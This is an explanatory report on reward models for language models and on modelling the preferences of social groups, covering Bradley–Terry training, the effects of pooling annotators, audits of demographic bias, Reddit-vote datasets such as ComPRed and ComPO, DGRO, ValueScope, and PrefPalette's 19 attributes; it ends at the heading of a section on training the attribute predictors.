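# Modelling the Preferences of Social Groups with Latent Attributes in Reward Models

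## Reward models and the problem of the average user

A reward model gives a text a score. Developers train it on people's choices between texts, so that preferred texts score higher, and then use the scores to train language models such as those behind chatbots. The usual reward model applies one scoring function to everybody, so it models an average user, who may not closely resemble any actual person.

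One way to improve reward models is to model social groups, describing each group by the properties it tends to value in a text, such as formality, humour, empathy or respect for tradition. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) is the main example. It is a reward model that uses 19 such properties to predict which comments people vote up in different Reddit communities.

### From comparisons to scores

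The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one somebody preferred. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors to rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs.

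To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If response a scores 2.0 and response b scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose a over b 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters, so a single score means nothing on its own.

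Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual label. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose a and 1.70 if they chose b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this training method amounts to logistic regression on score differences. For this reason, researchers judge a reward model partly by its preference accuracy, the percentage of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred text gets the higher score.

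Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scores a response y as β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)). This score measures how much more likely y has become under the model in training (π) than under the starting model (π₀), scaled by a constant β.

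### What pooling does to two groups

The formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Suppose annotators compare a formal reply with a joking one. One group, 70% of the annotators, chooses the formal reply nine times out of ten, and the other 30% choose the joking reply just as often. In the pooled data, the formal reply wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.66 (the matching digits are a coincidence).

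| Annotators | Choose the formal reply | Score gap, formal minus joking, if trained on these labels alone | Labels that the pooled model predicts correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group (70%) | 90% | +2.20 | 90% |
| Smaller group (30%) | 10% | −2.20 | 10% |
| Everyone | 66% | +0.66 | 66% |

So the pooled model keeps the larger group's ranking, with less than a third of its margin, and applies that ranking to people who mostly want the opposite. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model cannot distinguish this population from one in which every person chooses the formal reply 66% of the time. Both populations would produce the same pooled labels.

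Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that, in general, the best-fitting single reward model reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They also derived a lower bound on the distance between this model's parameters and those that suit a given group. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They then trained single reward models on mixtures of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. With equal groups, accuracy was 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other. At two to one, it was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority, slightly below chance, and at ten to one it was 71.6% and 42.0%. Because the annotators were simulated and the researchers chose the two groups for their differences, these results illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how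 large the effect is among real people.

With three or more responses, pooling can depart from majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Pooled training therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Annotators can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under that rule.

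Pooling also loses most of the information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most users say no, and training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Put invented numbers on it: if the information costs each of the 80% who are well off 1 unit of usefulness and gives each of the others 20, then mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units per user on average, and it still loses 80% of the comparisons. (The opposite policy has its own danger, as they note, because it would hand influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.)

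DPO has the same problems because it changes where the score is stored but still learns from the pooled labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point explicitly.

### Whose preferences existing reward models match

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT mostly followed their labelers' preferences and their own. Outsiders don't know who supplied the labels for most later reward models, so researchers have compared the finished models with people whose backgrounds are known.

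Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100 (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). The researchers used these ratings to form pairs and counted how often a reward model ranked a pair the same way as the participant. They did this for groups defined by nine characteristics, including age, gender, religion, ethnicity and location, and reported the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched group.

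The gap ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location, and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion, depending on the reward model.

The religion figure is somewhat doubtful because several of the groups are very small. The data include 711 non-religious participants and 458 Christians but only ten Buddhists, six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs, and the gap between the highest and lowest of many small groups will be large by chance alone. The location gaps rest on bigger groups (the smallest in the comparison has 43 people) and were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. However, the test seems to treat every pair as independent even though each person contributed many, so the reported p-values are probably too small. Real differences of several points probably exist between regions, but the size of the religious differences is not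 yet known.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied opinions instead of chatbot answers. Its main data were 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle had seven open reward models score every answer option, converted the scores for each question into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's actual answers. Overall closeness depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by closeness was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models, and the differences in rank between groups were far larger than chance would produce. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

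Converting scores into percentages is delicate because each reward model has its own arbitrary scale. A model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly equal percentages, which will most closely match the most internally divided groups. This could explain some of the stable ordering. Most of Elle's data also date from 2024, and newer reward models score better on standard benchmarks.

Reward models with better benchmark scores aren't reliably less socially biased, though. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models for stereotyping. Among the 24 with published benchmark results, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) and, if anything, gender stereotypes less (−0.37). Scores can also be biased by who is asking. *Aligning Language Models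 Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, systematically scored identical responses higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

Two simple fixes have had limited success. Elle tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, using three wordings, but most models matched the groups better without the instruction. Li, Fang and colleagues retrained reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. In one small model, this cut the average gap in agreement from 5.9 to 3.4 points, but accuracy on a standard test of chat responses fell from 94.4% to 88.8%. The retrained model also still uses a single scoring function for everyone, so it does not represent what any particular group wants.

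### Describing a group by what it values

Li, Sclar and colleagues take their alternative from psychology. In multi-attribute decision making, a person judges an option along several dimensions and gives each dimension a weight that depends on the context. Humour, for example, matters a lot in stand-up comedy but much less in a news report. The work that Li, Sclar and colleagues cite for this idea includes papers from the 1990s by Slovic and by Bettman, Luce and Payne. If groups differ mainly in the weights they give these dimensions, each group can be described by a list of its weights.

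In the simplest version, the score of a text for a group is a weighted sum. Return to the two replies and rate each from 0 to 1:

| | Formality | Humour | Score for the larger group | Score for the smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reply | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Joking reply | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Here the larger group puts a weight of 4 on formality and 0 on humour, and the smaller group does the reverse. The score gaps between the two texts are then +2.2 and −2.2, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to preferences of 90% and 10%. Pooling had combined these into 66%. Both groups use the same ratings of the texts and differ only in their weights, which a person can read. PrefPalette replaces these fixed weights with ones that a neural network computes for each text.

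Separate reward models for the two groups would fit these choices just as well. But attributes might let the model use what it has learned about texts across groups, and might give some idea of why a group prefers what it does. For both purposes, the attributes need to predict people's choices, but they don't need to describe correctly what goes on in people's heads.

In this report, a group is a set of people whose preferences a researcher models together. It can be defined by membership of a forum, demographics, or a history of similar choices. An attribute is a nameable property of a text that can affect how people judge it, such as sarcasm or an appeal to tradition. An attribute is latent if the preference data do not label it. For example, the data record that readers preferred one comment to another, and the model has to infer from the wording how sarcastic each comment is. A feature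 is any piece of information that a model receives as input, such as an estimate of a text's sarcasm or the name of a forum.

In work on fairness, "attribute" often refers to a property of people, as in the nine "sensitive attributes" in the audit by Li, Fang and colleagues, which include age and religion. From here on, "attribute" without a qualifier means a property of a text, and "demographic characteristic" means a property of a person. The two can be completely unrelated. A forum's members may share a taste for dry humour while differing in age, religion and nationality, and a text can appeal to tradition regardless of who wrote it.

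There is some direct evidence that groups weight attributes differently. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that a language model have attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. Li, Fang and colleagues compared the average ratings and found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for example, tended to rate creativity, diversity and personalization higher. But these ratings are people's own accounts of what they value, and people like to give respectable answers. Li, Sclar and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers a response recommending a nature documentary to one recommending a reality show, but would rather watch the reality show. They therefore trained their model on votes that people had cast during their normal use of a forum.

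## Community votes as evidence of group preferences

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. Members write posts, comment on them, and vote comments up or down. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Voters are unpaid, so the scores record choices they made for their own reasons, and there are far more votes than paid annotators could supply. However, Reddit publishes only the totals, so researchers know which community a vote came from but not which person.

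### Turning votes into pairs

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ComPRed dataset from an archive of Reddit threads. It covers 187 subreddits in five themes: science (71), politics (63), gender and sexuality (37), finance (11) and history (5). Subreddits within a theme discuss similar topics but often differ in values or norms. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule.

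The post is the prompt, and the comments that reply directly to it are the responses. One comment counts as preferred to another in the same thread if it appeared later and received more votes. The order matters because early comments have longer to collect votes, so their lead may reflect only a head start. Kumar and colleagues took this rule from an earlier dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), along with a second rule that the preferred comment must have at least twice as many votes.

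Suppose three comments answer a question about mortgages:

| Comment | Time | Net votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9:00 | 12 |
| B | 9:40 | 30 |
| C | 11:00 | 20 |

B appeared after A and has 2.5 times as many votes, so the thread adds "B preferred to A" to the dataset. C also appeared after A, but it has only 1.7 times as many votes, so that pair is excluded. B has more votes than C, but it appeared earlier and had more time to collect them, so that pair is excluded too.

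Further filters deal with other distortions. Kumar and colleagues explain the timing rule, but most of the other reasons below are inferred from what each filter removes.

| Rule | Distortion that it reduces |
| --- | --- |
| The preferred comment appeared later | Extra time for early comments to collect votes |
| It has at least twice as many votes | Near-ties that a few voters could have reversed |
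| Neither comment has over five times as many sentences as the other | A general preference for long or short answers |
| No pinned comments | Votes due to a prominent place that moderators chose |
| No comments by the post's author, and none that someone later edited or deleted | Votes for the author's role, or for wording that has since changed |
| No images, links or mentions of users | Votes for something that the model cannot see |
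| At most five pairs from each thread | The influence of a few very busy threads |

The remaining filters keep only English-language questions without adult content. They make the data suitable for training a model to answer questions, but they don't correct bias in the votes.

The resulting 1,371,271 training pairs are spread very unevenly across themes and subreddits. Just over half come from the gender and sexuality theme and 2% from history. r/childfree supplies 113,874 pairs, while r/transsupport supplies 53.

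Under these rules, the preferred comment is always the later one, so a model could learn to reward any wording typical of later comments. The paper also mentions no minimum number of votes, so a lead of 4 to 2 would apparently count as much as one of 400 to 200.

### Giving the model the community's name

The simplest group feature is a community identifier. Kumar and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the prompt, so that the reward model scores a response given both the question and the community. The name helps only if it changes how the model scores some kinds of response relative to others. For example, the model might learn to give more credit for cited sources when the prompt begins with "r/AskHistorians". Raising every score in a community equally wouldn't help, because both comments in a pair come from the same subreddit and the difference between their scores would stay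 the same.

They trained reward models with and without the name, starting from Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta:

| Theme | Test pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |

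The improvements are small. The 1.1-point gain in history amounts to about eight test pairs and could easily be chance. The 1.2-point gain in gender and sexuality is much more convincing because it amounts to about 220 pairs.

A question often reveals which community it was posted in. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the post alone. Its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 96 for r/childfree but only 31 for r/Conservative. A reward model can make the same inference, so even the version without the community's name can partly adapt to the group. We therefore can't conclude that communities mostly want the same things. The identifier should help most where communities ask similar questions and want different answers.

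Conditioning on a community identifier is the baseline that attribute-based models such as PrefPalette have to beat. An identifier is very easy to add, but it doesn't show what the community likes, and it doesn't help with a community that was absent from the training data.

### Language models trained on the votes

Kumar and colleagues also used the pairs to train language models with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They call the version that receives the subreddit's name ComPO. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers to a question would get more upvotes in the given subreddit.

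| Theme | ComPO's wins against DPO without the name | ComPO's wins against itself with a random subreddit's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The second comparison better tests whether the model has learned about particular communities, because the same model writes both answers and only the community name differs. The correct name helped in every theme, most of all in politics. It helped only slightly in finance, perhaps because the random name came from the same theme, and r/personalfinance and r/povertyfinance may want similar advice.

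One r/Conservative user asked for news sources that are right about 90% of the time. The model that wasn't given the subreddit's name recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. ComPO's answer would clearly do better in that subreddit, but the votes don't measure how accurate the sources are.

For the human evaluation, three people compared the two models' answers to each question, with about 30 questions from each of eight subreddits. They preferred ComPO's answer in 46.5% of judgements and the other model's in 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. ComPO's lead was largest in r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), while the results for history were mixed. Kumar and colleagues had trouble recruiting members of the subreddits, so they looked for Reddit users who resembled them, such as women for r/AskWomen.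 Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes first.

Like GPT-4, these judges were predicting votes rather than giving their own preferences, and they were instructed to treat factual mistakes as minor. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So there is fair evidence that ComPO produces answers that look more popular, but no evidence yet that community members would find them more useful.

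### What a vote measures

People respond to more than the text when they vote. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) distinguishes the effects of an answer's position on the page, its existing votes, and its author's reputation. ComPRed leaves out usernames, which protects privacy but makes it impossible to correct for reputation.

The best evidence on how existing votes affect later ones comes from *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), an experiment on Reddit. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers randomly gave 96,486 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. A single downvote reduced the final score by 37.4% on average, not counting the downvote itself. A single upvote did not significantly raise the average final score.

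If two comments are equally good and one gets an unlucky early downvote, the other will therefore end up with about 1.6 times as many votes on average. That is below ComPRed's threshold of 2, so the ratio rule offers some protection. But scores vary widely around the average, and many such pairs could still pass. The experiment used comments on posts that were rising on Reddit's front page, so the effect may be different in a quiet subreddit.

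Early comments also get more votes than their extra hours of visibility would explain. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) simulated voters who arrive at mental-health forums at a steady rate and vote at random for any comment already there. Real early comments received even more votes than those in the simulation. ComPRed's timing rule handles this well because it keeps only pairs in which the earlier comment lost despite this advantage. However, the rule also excludes all the cases in which the earlier comment won because it was better.

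Two studies suggest that net votes reflect the preferences of a small and active part of a community, though their figures are about a decade old. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) recorded a year of activity by 309 volunteers on Reddit. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their interactions with the site. For 73% of the posts they rated, the volunteers voted without first opening the post or its comments. This is less worrying for votes on comments, which people can usually read in full before they vote. Voting is probably rarer still among all visitors. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that 0.25% of daily visitors vote.

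People who disagree with the majority are especially likely to be missing. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed 58 members of political subreddits about opinions they considered acceptable to post there. Participants said they would be likely to post an opinion in 47.2% of cases when they thought most members shared it, but in only 27.9% when they thought they were in the minority. They were also less likely to upvote someone else's comment expressing a minority view, so these views get fewer comments and fewer upvotes. On r/politics, 74.4% of the links people shared had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. The survey is small and relies on what people say they would do, but the direction of the effect is plausible. ComPRed can't detect any of this, because it treats each community as if its members agreed.

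Finally, people can like an answer that is wrong. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that some moderators don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality, particularly in communities like r/AskHistorians. They don't dispute that votes show what a community likes. ComPRed's labels likewise seem to be decent evidence of what was popular with the people who voted, but weak evidence of what members would endorse on reflection.

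### How writing style relates to votes

For an attribute-based model, it matters whether votes depend on nameable properties of the text. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) provide some large-scale evidence on this in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers. They took 10,000 questions from 20 advice and support communities and collected 14.68 million comments from the threads that the search retrieved, which spanned 8,590 communities. They then related ten measures of writing style to each comment's vote rank within its thread, which removes differences in topic and audience size.

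More formal comments ranked higher. Comments that drew on personal experience or expressed positive emotion ranked lower, which is surprising because the people asking the questions wanted advice and support. Toxic and negative comments ranked very slightly higher (coefficients of 0.011 and 0.016, on a scale where the lowest rank is 0 and the highest is 1). These results are averages over threads from thousands of communities, and they don't prove that style affects votes. For instance, formal comments might more often be direct replies to the post, and more people see direct replies.

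Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts in 100 subreddits and tried to isolate the effect of wording by controlling for the author's history, the timing and the community. Clear, readable writing raised the odds of a high score by about 40% for each standard deviation, and tentative wording lowered them. Toxicity lowered the odds by about 5%, whereas in the study of comments it was associated with higher scores. Newcomers had about 6% lower odds than established members, which is some evidence of reputation bias. The two studies also differ in their communities and methods, so the contrast over toxicity may have several causes. Still, it would be risky to assume that an attribute is valued equally everywhere on Reddit.

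Votes already influence which comments reach people through AI. In the audit, the comments that Reddit Answers used had a median rank of 0.91 within their threads, compared with 0.45 for those it did not use. If the votes are biased, the search feature is likely to pass on some of that bias.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by paying people to compare responses. They then know who the people are, can show everybody the same options, and can hide other people's choices. But somebody has to supply the responses, and this can ruin the data.

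To see why, return to the weighted-sum model. The score gap between responses 1 and 2 is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where the w's are the group's weights for the attributes, and the a's and b's are the ratings of the two responses. If both responses are equally religious, the difference for that attribute is zero and its weight disappears from the formula. Labels on such pairs can't reveal how much the group values religion, no matter how many of them there are.

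*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds.

Language models tend to produce such one-sided sets. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, and others contrasted an emphasis on security ("survival") with one on individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering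 the same prompts in English almost always leaned towards secular and individualist values. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security.

The remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name any values.

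Zhang and colleagues then tested how this affects training. They took the prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations from 75 countries, and had GPT-4o label the responses as if it always favoured one value, such as tradition. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, fine-tuning barely moved a language model towards that value, and its answers beat the original model's at close to the chance rate. With the deliberately varied responses, fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. The labels were artificial, and GPT-4o also scored the results. This setup can isolate the effect of the candidate responses, but it doesn't measure how well the methods would learn from real people.

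They used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The 15,000 people took part only in the survey. Of the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses.

That overlap allows a comparison that ComPRed doesn't. Members of r/AskMen and r/AskWomen vote on different comments under different posts, so their labels could differ because of their tastes or because of the material. Comments by real people probably vary more than the outputs of a few language models. But forums have a similar problem, because if members don't post views they expect to be unpopular, the model gets no data on how the community would have voted on them.

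### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have neither paid annotators nor usable votes. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes DGRO, a method that needs no preference labels. It assumes that a community's past messages show what the community accepts, because members ignore or remove messages that don't fit. DGRO then treats a response that resembles many accepted messages as preferred to one that resembles few.

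The method first converts every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new prompt, it finds the 150 most similar past contexts and collects the responses that people gave there. It scores a candidate response with embedding x by its average closeness to those responses:

density(x) = average over j of exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here xⱼ is the embedding of a past response, ‖x − xⱼ‖ is its distance from the candidate, and σ sets how quickly the past response's contribution to the density falls with distance. The candidate with the higher density becomes the preferred response in an artificial preference pair, which DPO can train on like any other pair.

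Gerard and Volkova checked these artificial preferences against real votes in seven subreddits from SHP. DGRO's density score picked the more popular comment in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, and a reward model trained on vote labels did so in 65–80%. The density score was nearly as accurate as the reward model in r/AskHistorians (72% vs. 74%) but much less accurate in r/AskCulinary (57% vs. 72%). The density score was generally more accurate where the vote was more lopsided.

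In this test, the pool of past responses included comments that had lost on votes as well as those that had won. The method therefore measured how typical a comment was for its context, and typical comments were somewhat more popular. This finding is useful, but it also suggests that the method gives low scores to unusual answers that members would love.

The researchers then trained small language models for communities without preference labels, including three sets of eating-disorder support communities and a Russian-language forum documenting a conflict. Language models judged which answers were more relevant and authentic, after their judgments were checked against those of experts on 200 examples. In the paper's main results, DGRO won 54–58% of comparisons with a model that only learned to imitate the community's messages. The gain is modest, and the test partly rewards the resemblance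 to the community that DGRO trains for.

Eating-disorder forums show why resembling a community may be a bad goal. If members regularly encourage dangerous dieting, DGRO will treat that encouragement as preferred. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance isn't endorsement or consent. They add that the data leave out people who only read and people who have left, perhaps because of the norms that the model learns. They recommend using DGRO only to study a community unless the community consents and there is outside oversight.

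A density score can indicate that a reply would fit in but, like the community identifier, it doesn't show why. The reason could be the reply's formality, its humour or something else.

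## Choosing attributes and measuring them in text

To find out whether a community rewards formality, humour or something else, researchers must first measure how formal or funny each comment is. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used language models to do this. It is the forerunner of PrefPalette, and the two papers have three authors in common.

### Approval as a curve

ValueScope builds on the return potential model, which Jackson introduced in 1966 to describe social norms. The model's return potential curve shows how strongly a group would approve of each amount of a behaviour, such as talking in a meeting. The curve's highest point is the amount the group likes best.

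To draw such curves for Reddit comments, Park and colleagues needed a scale for each attribute, a way to predict votes, and sets of comments that differ in only one attribute.

The six attributes each have two opposite ends: formality (casual to formal), politeness (rude to polite), supportiveness (toxic to supportive), sarcasm (genuine to sarcastic), humour (serious to humorous) and verbosity (concise to verbose). Verbosity is measured by character count. For each of the others, GPT-4 compared 1,250 pairs of comments per topic and picked the comment in each pair that was, for example, more formal. Small classifiers then learned to make the same choices.

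A comment's score on an attribute is its win rate, the share of comparisons with other comments that it wins. A formality score of 0.2 means that the classifier rated the comment more formal than 20% of the comments it was compared with. Win rates rank comments but don't measure how much they differ. Raising a comment's score from 0.2 to 0.4 means making it rank above another fifth of the comments, which might require changing one word or rewriting the whole comment.

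The vote predictor is a language model that estimates a comment's net votes from its text, the post's title and the time. Each subreddit has its own predictor. Given two comments, the predictors identified the more popular one 73.9% of the time on average. Accuracy was about 62% with the comment's text alone and about 66% with the text and title. Adding the author's name didn't improve accuracy on average.

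Finally, Meta's Llama 3 8B produced counterfactual rewrites, which change one attribute of a comment while keeping its meaning and other attributes as constant as possible. It rewrote 50,000 comments from each subreddit at five levels of each attribute. Automatic filters then discarded a third of the rewrites, including refusals, garbled text and versions whose meaning had changed too much.

Park and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the comment "ty!", which has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2. The rewrite "thank you" has a formality of 0.4 and a predicted score of 5. Because both comments express thanks and both predictions are for the same post and time, Park and colleagues attribute the gain of 3 to the 0.2 increase in formality. Averaging such differences over many comments gives the curve.

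The post and the time stay fixed, so the predicted difference depends only on the comment's text, which on its own was a fairly weak predictor of votes. Averaging over thousands of comments removes random errors but not systematic ones, such as a tendency to misjudge machine-written text.

### What the curves showed in 13 communities

| Topic | Subreddits | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | r/askmen, r/askwomen, r/asktransgender | r/askmen disapproves more of toxic and rude comments and reacts less to humour |
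| Politics | r/democrats, r/republican, r/libertarian | r/libertarian has a stronger taste for supportive, formal and long comments |
| Science | r/askscience, r/asksciencediscussion, r/shittyaskscience | r/shittyaskscience, a parody, reacts weakly to every attribute and is more tolerant of toxic, casual and rude comments |
| Finance | r/stocks, r/pennystocks, r/wallstreetbets, r/wallstreetbetsnew | All four like humour, and r/wallstreetbets has the strongest dislike of serious comments |

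All 13 communities preferred supportive comments to toxic ones. r/democrats and r/republican had very similar tastes in sarcasm and humour, so communities can disagree about politics and still reward much the same tone.

r/wallstreetbets is known for its profanity, but of the finance subreddits it disapproved most strongly of casual and rude comments. The paper's results for r/askscience are contradictory. According to the main text, this community prefers serious comments, which fits its ban on jokes, but according to an appendix, it has a significantly stronger preference for humorous comments than the other science subreddits, perhaps because only good jokes survive moderation. Since the ban could explain either result, a curve's agreement with a community's rules is weak evidence that the curve is right.

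People who posted in both r/askscience and r/shittyaskscience wrote much more humorous and much less polite comments in r/shittyaskscience, which is better evidence that the scales measure real differences between comments.

Park and colleagues also checked the parts of the system separately:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Classifiers chose the same comment as most of three human annotators | 67–93% of pairs, depending on topic and attribute |
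| People found the rewrite at least roughly equivalent in meaning | 86% |
| People found the rewrite at least somewhat fluent | 96% (originals: 94%) |
| People thought the rewrite could appear in that subreddit | 71% (originals: 91%) |
| People thought a human wrote the rewrite | 50% (originals: 81%) |
| GPT-4o agreed that the attribute had moved as intended | 90% |
| ValueScope's own scales agreed | 80% (sarcasm: 64%) |

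The human annotators agreed only moderately on which comment had more of an attribute (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56), so no classifier could match all of them. The researchers chose the final classifiers by their scores on this same test, so the results slightly overstate how well the classifiers perform.

The rewrites are the weaker part, especially in politics, where people thought only 13% of them were written by humans and said that "politically correct" wording made the text seem machine-written. None of the checks measured whether the other attributes had stayed the same. For example, a more formal rewrite might also have been more polite, which Park and colleagues could have tested with their politeness scale.

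### Why one weight may not be enough

In the politics subreddits, approval hardly changed between formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. The weighted sum from the start of this report can't represent this pattern because it gives formality a single weight, so each step towards formality adds the same amount to the score. The model would therefore penalise very casual comments too little and wrongly score formal comments above neutral ones.

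A preference that peaks in the middle is a worse problem for a linear score. Suppose a community likes moderately formal replies. Three replies have formality ratings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the middle one beats each of the others 90% of the time. If the score is w × formality, the middle reply leads the casual one by 0.4w and the very formal one by −0.4w, so no value of w makes both leads positive. If the two comparisons are equally common, training will set w to 0, and the model will predict 50% for both. It will then treat formality as irrelevant even though the community has strong views about it, and more data won't fix this.

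One solution is to add the square of the rating as a second feature. If a is the formality rating, a score of 13.7 × (a − a²) puts the middle reply about 2.2 ahead of both others, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to the correct 90%. PrefPalette instead lets the weights depend on the text.

### PrefPalette's 19 attributes

PrefPalette uses nine "sociolinguistic norms", which describe how a comment sounds. They are ValueScope's six attributes plus directness, assertiveness and empathy. The other ten attributes are values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and they describe the aims a comment appeals to.

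Schwartz developed the theory to compare people, mainly through questionnaires. It holds that people across cultures recognize the same ten basic values but give them different priorities. The values form a circle, in which neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between concern for others (self-transcendence) and concern for their own success (self-enhancement).

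| Value | What it emphasizes | Part of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people or resources | Self-enhancement |
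| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Self-transcendence |

(Schwartz and others later refined the ten values into 19, as a guide from GESIS, a German social science institute, explains. That list has nothing to do with PrefPalette's 19 attributes.)

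Formality is easier to define in a comment than tradition, because a comment could defend a custom, attack it or merely mention it. PrefPalette has a single scale for each value, and Li and colleagues don't explain how a comment that attacks tradition should score relative to one on an unrelated topic.

### Training the attribute predictors

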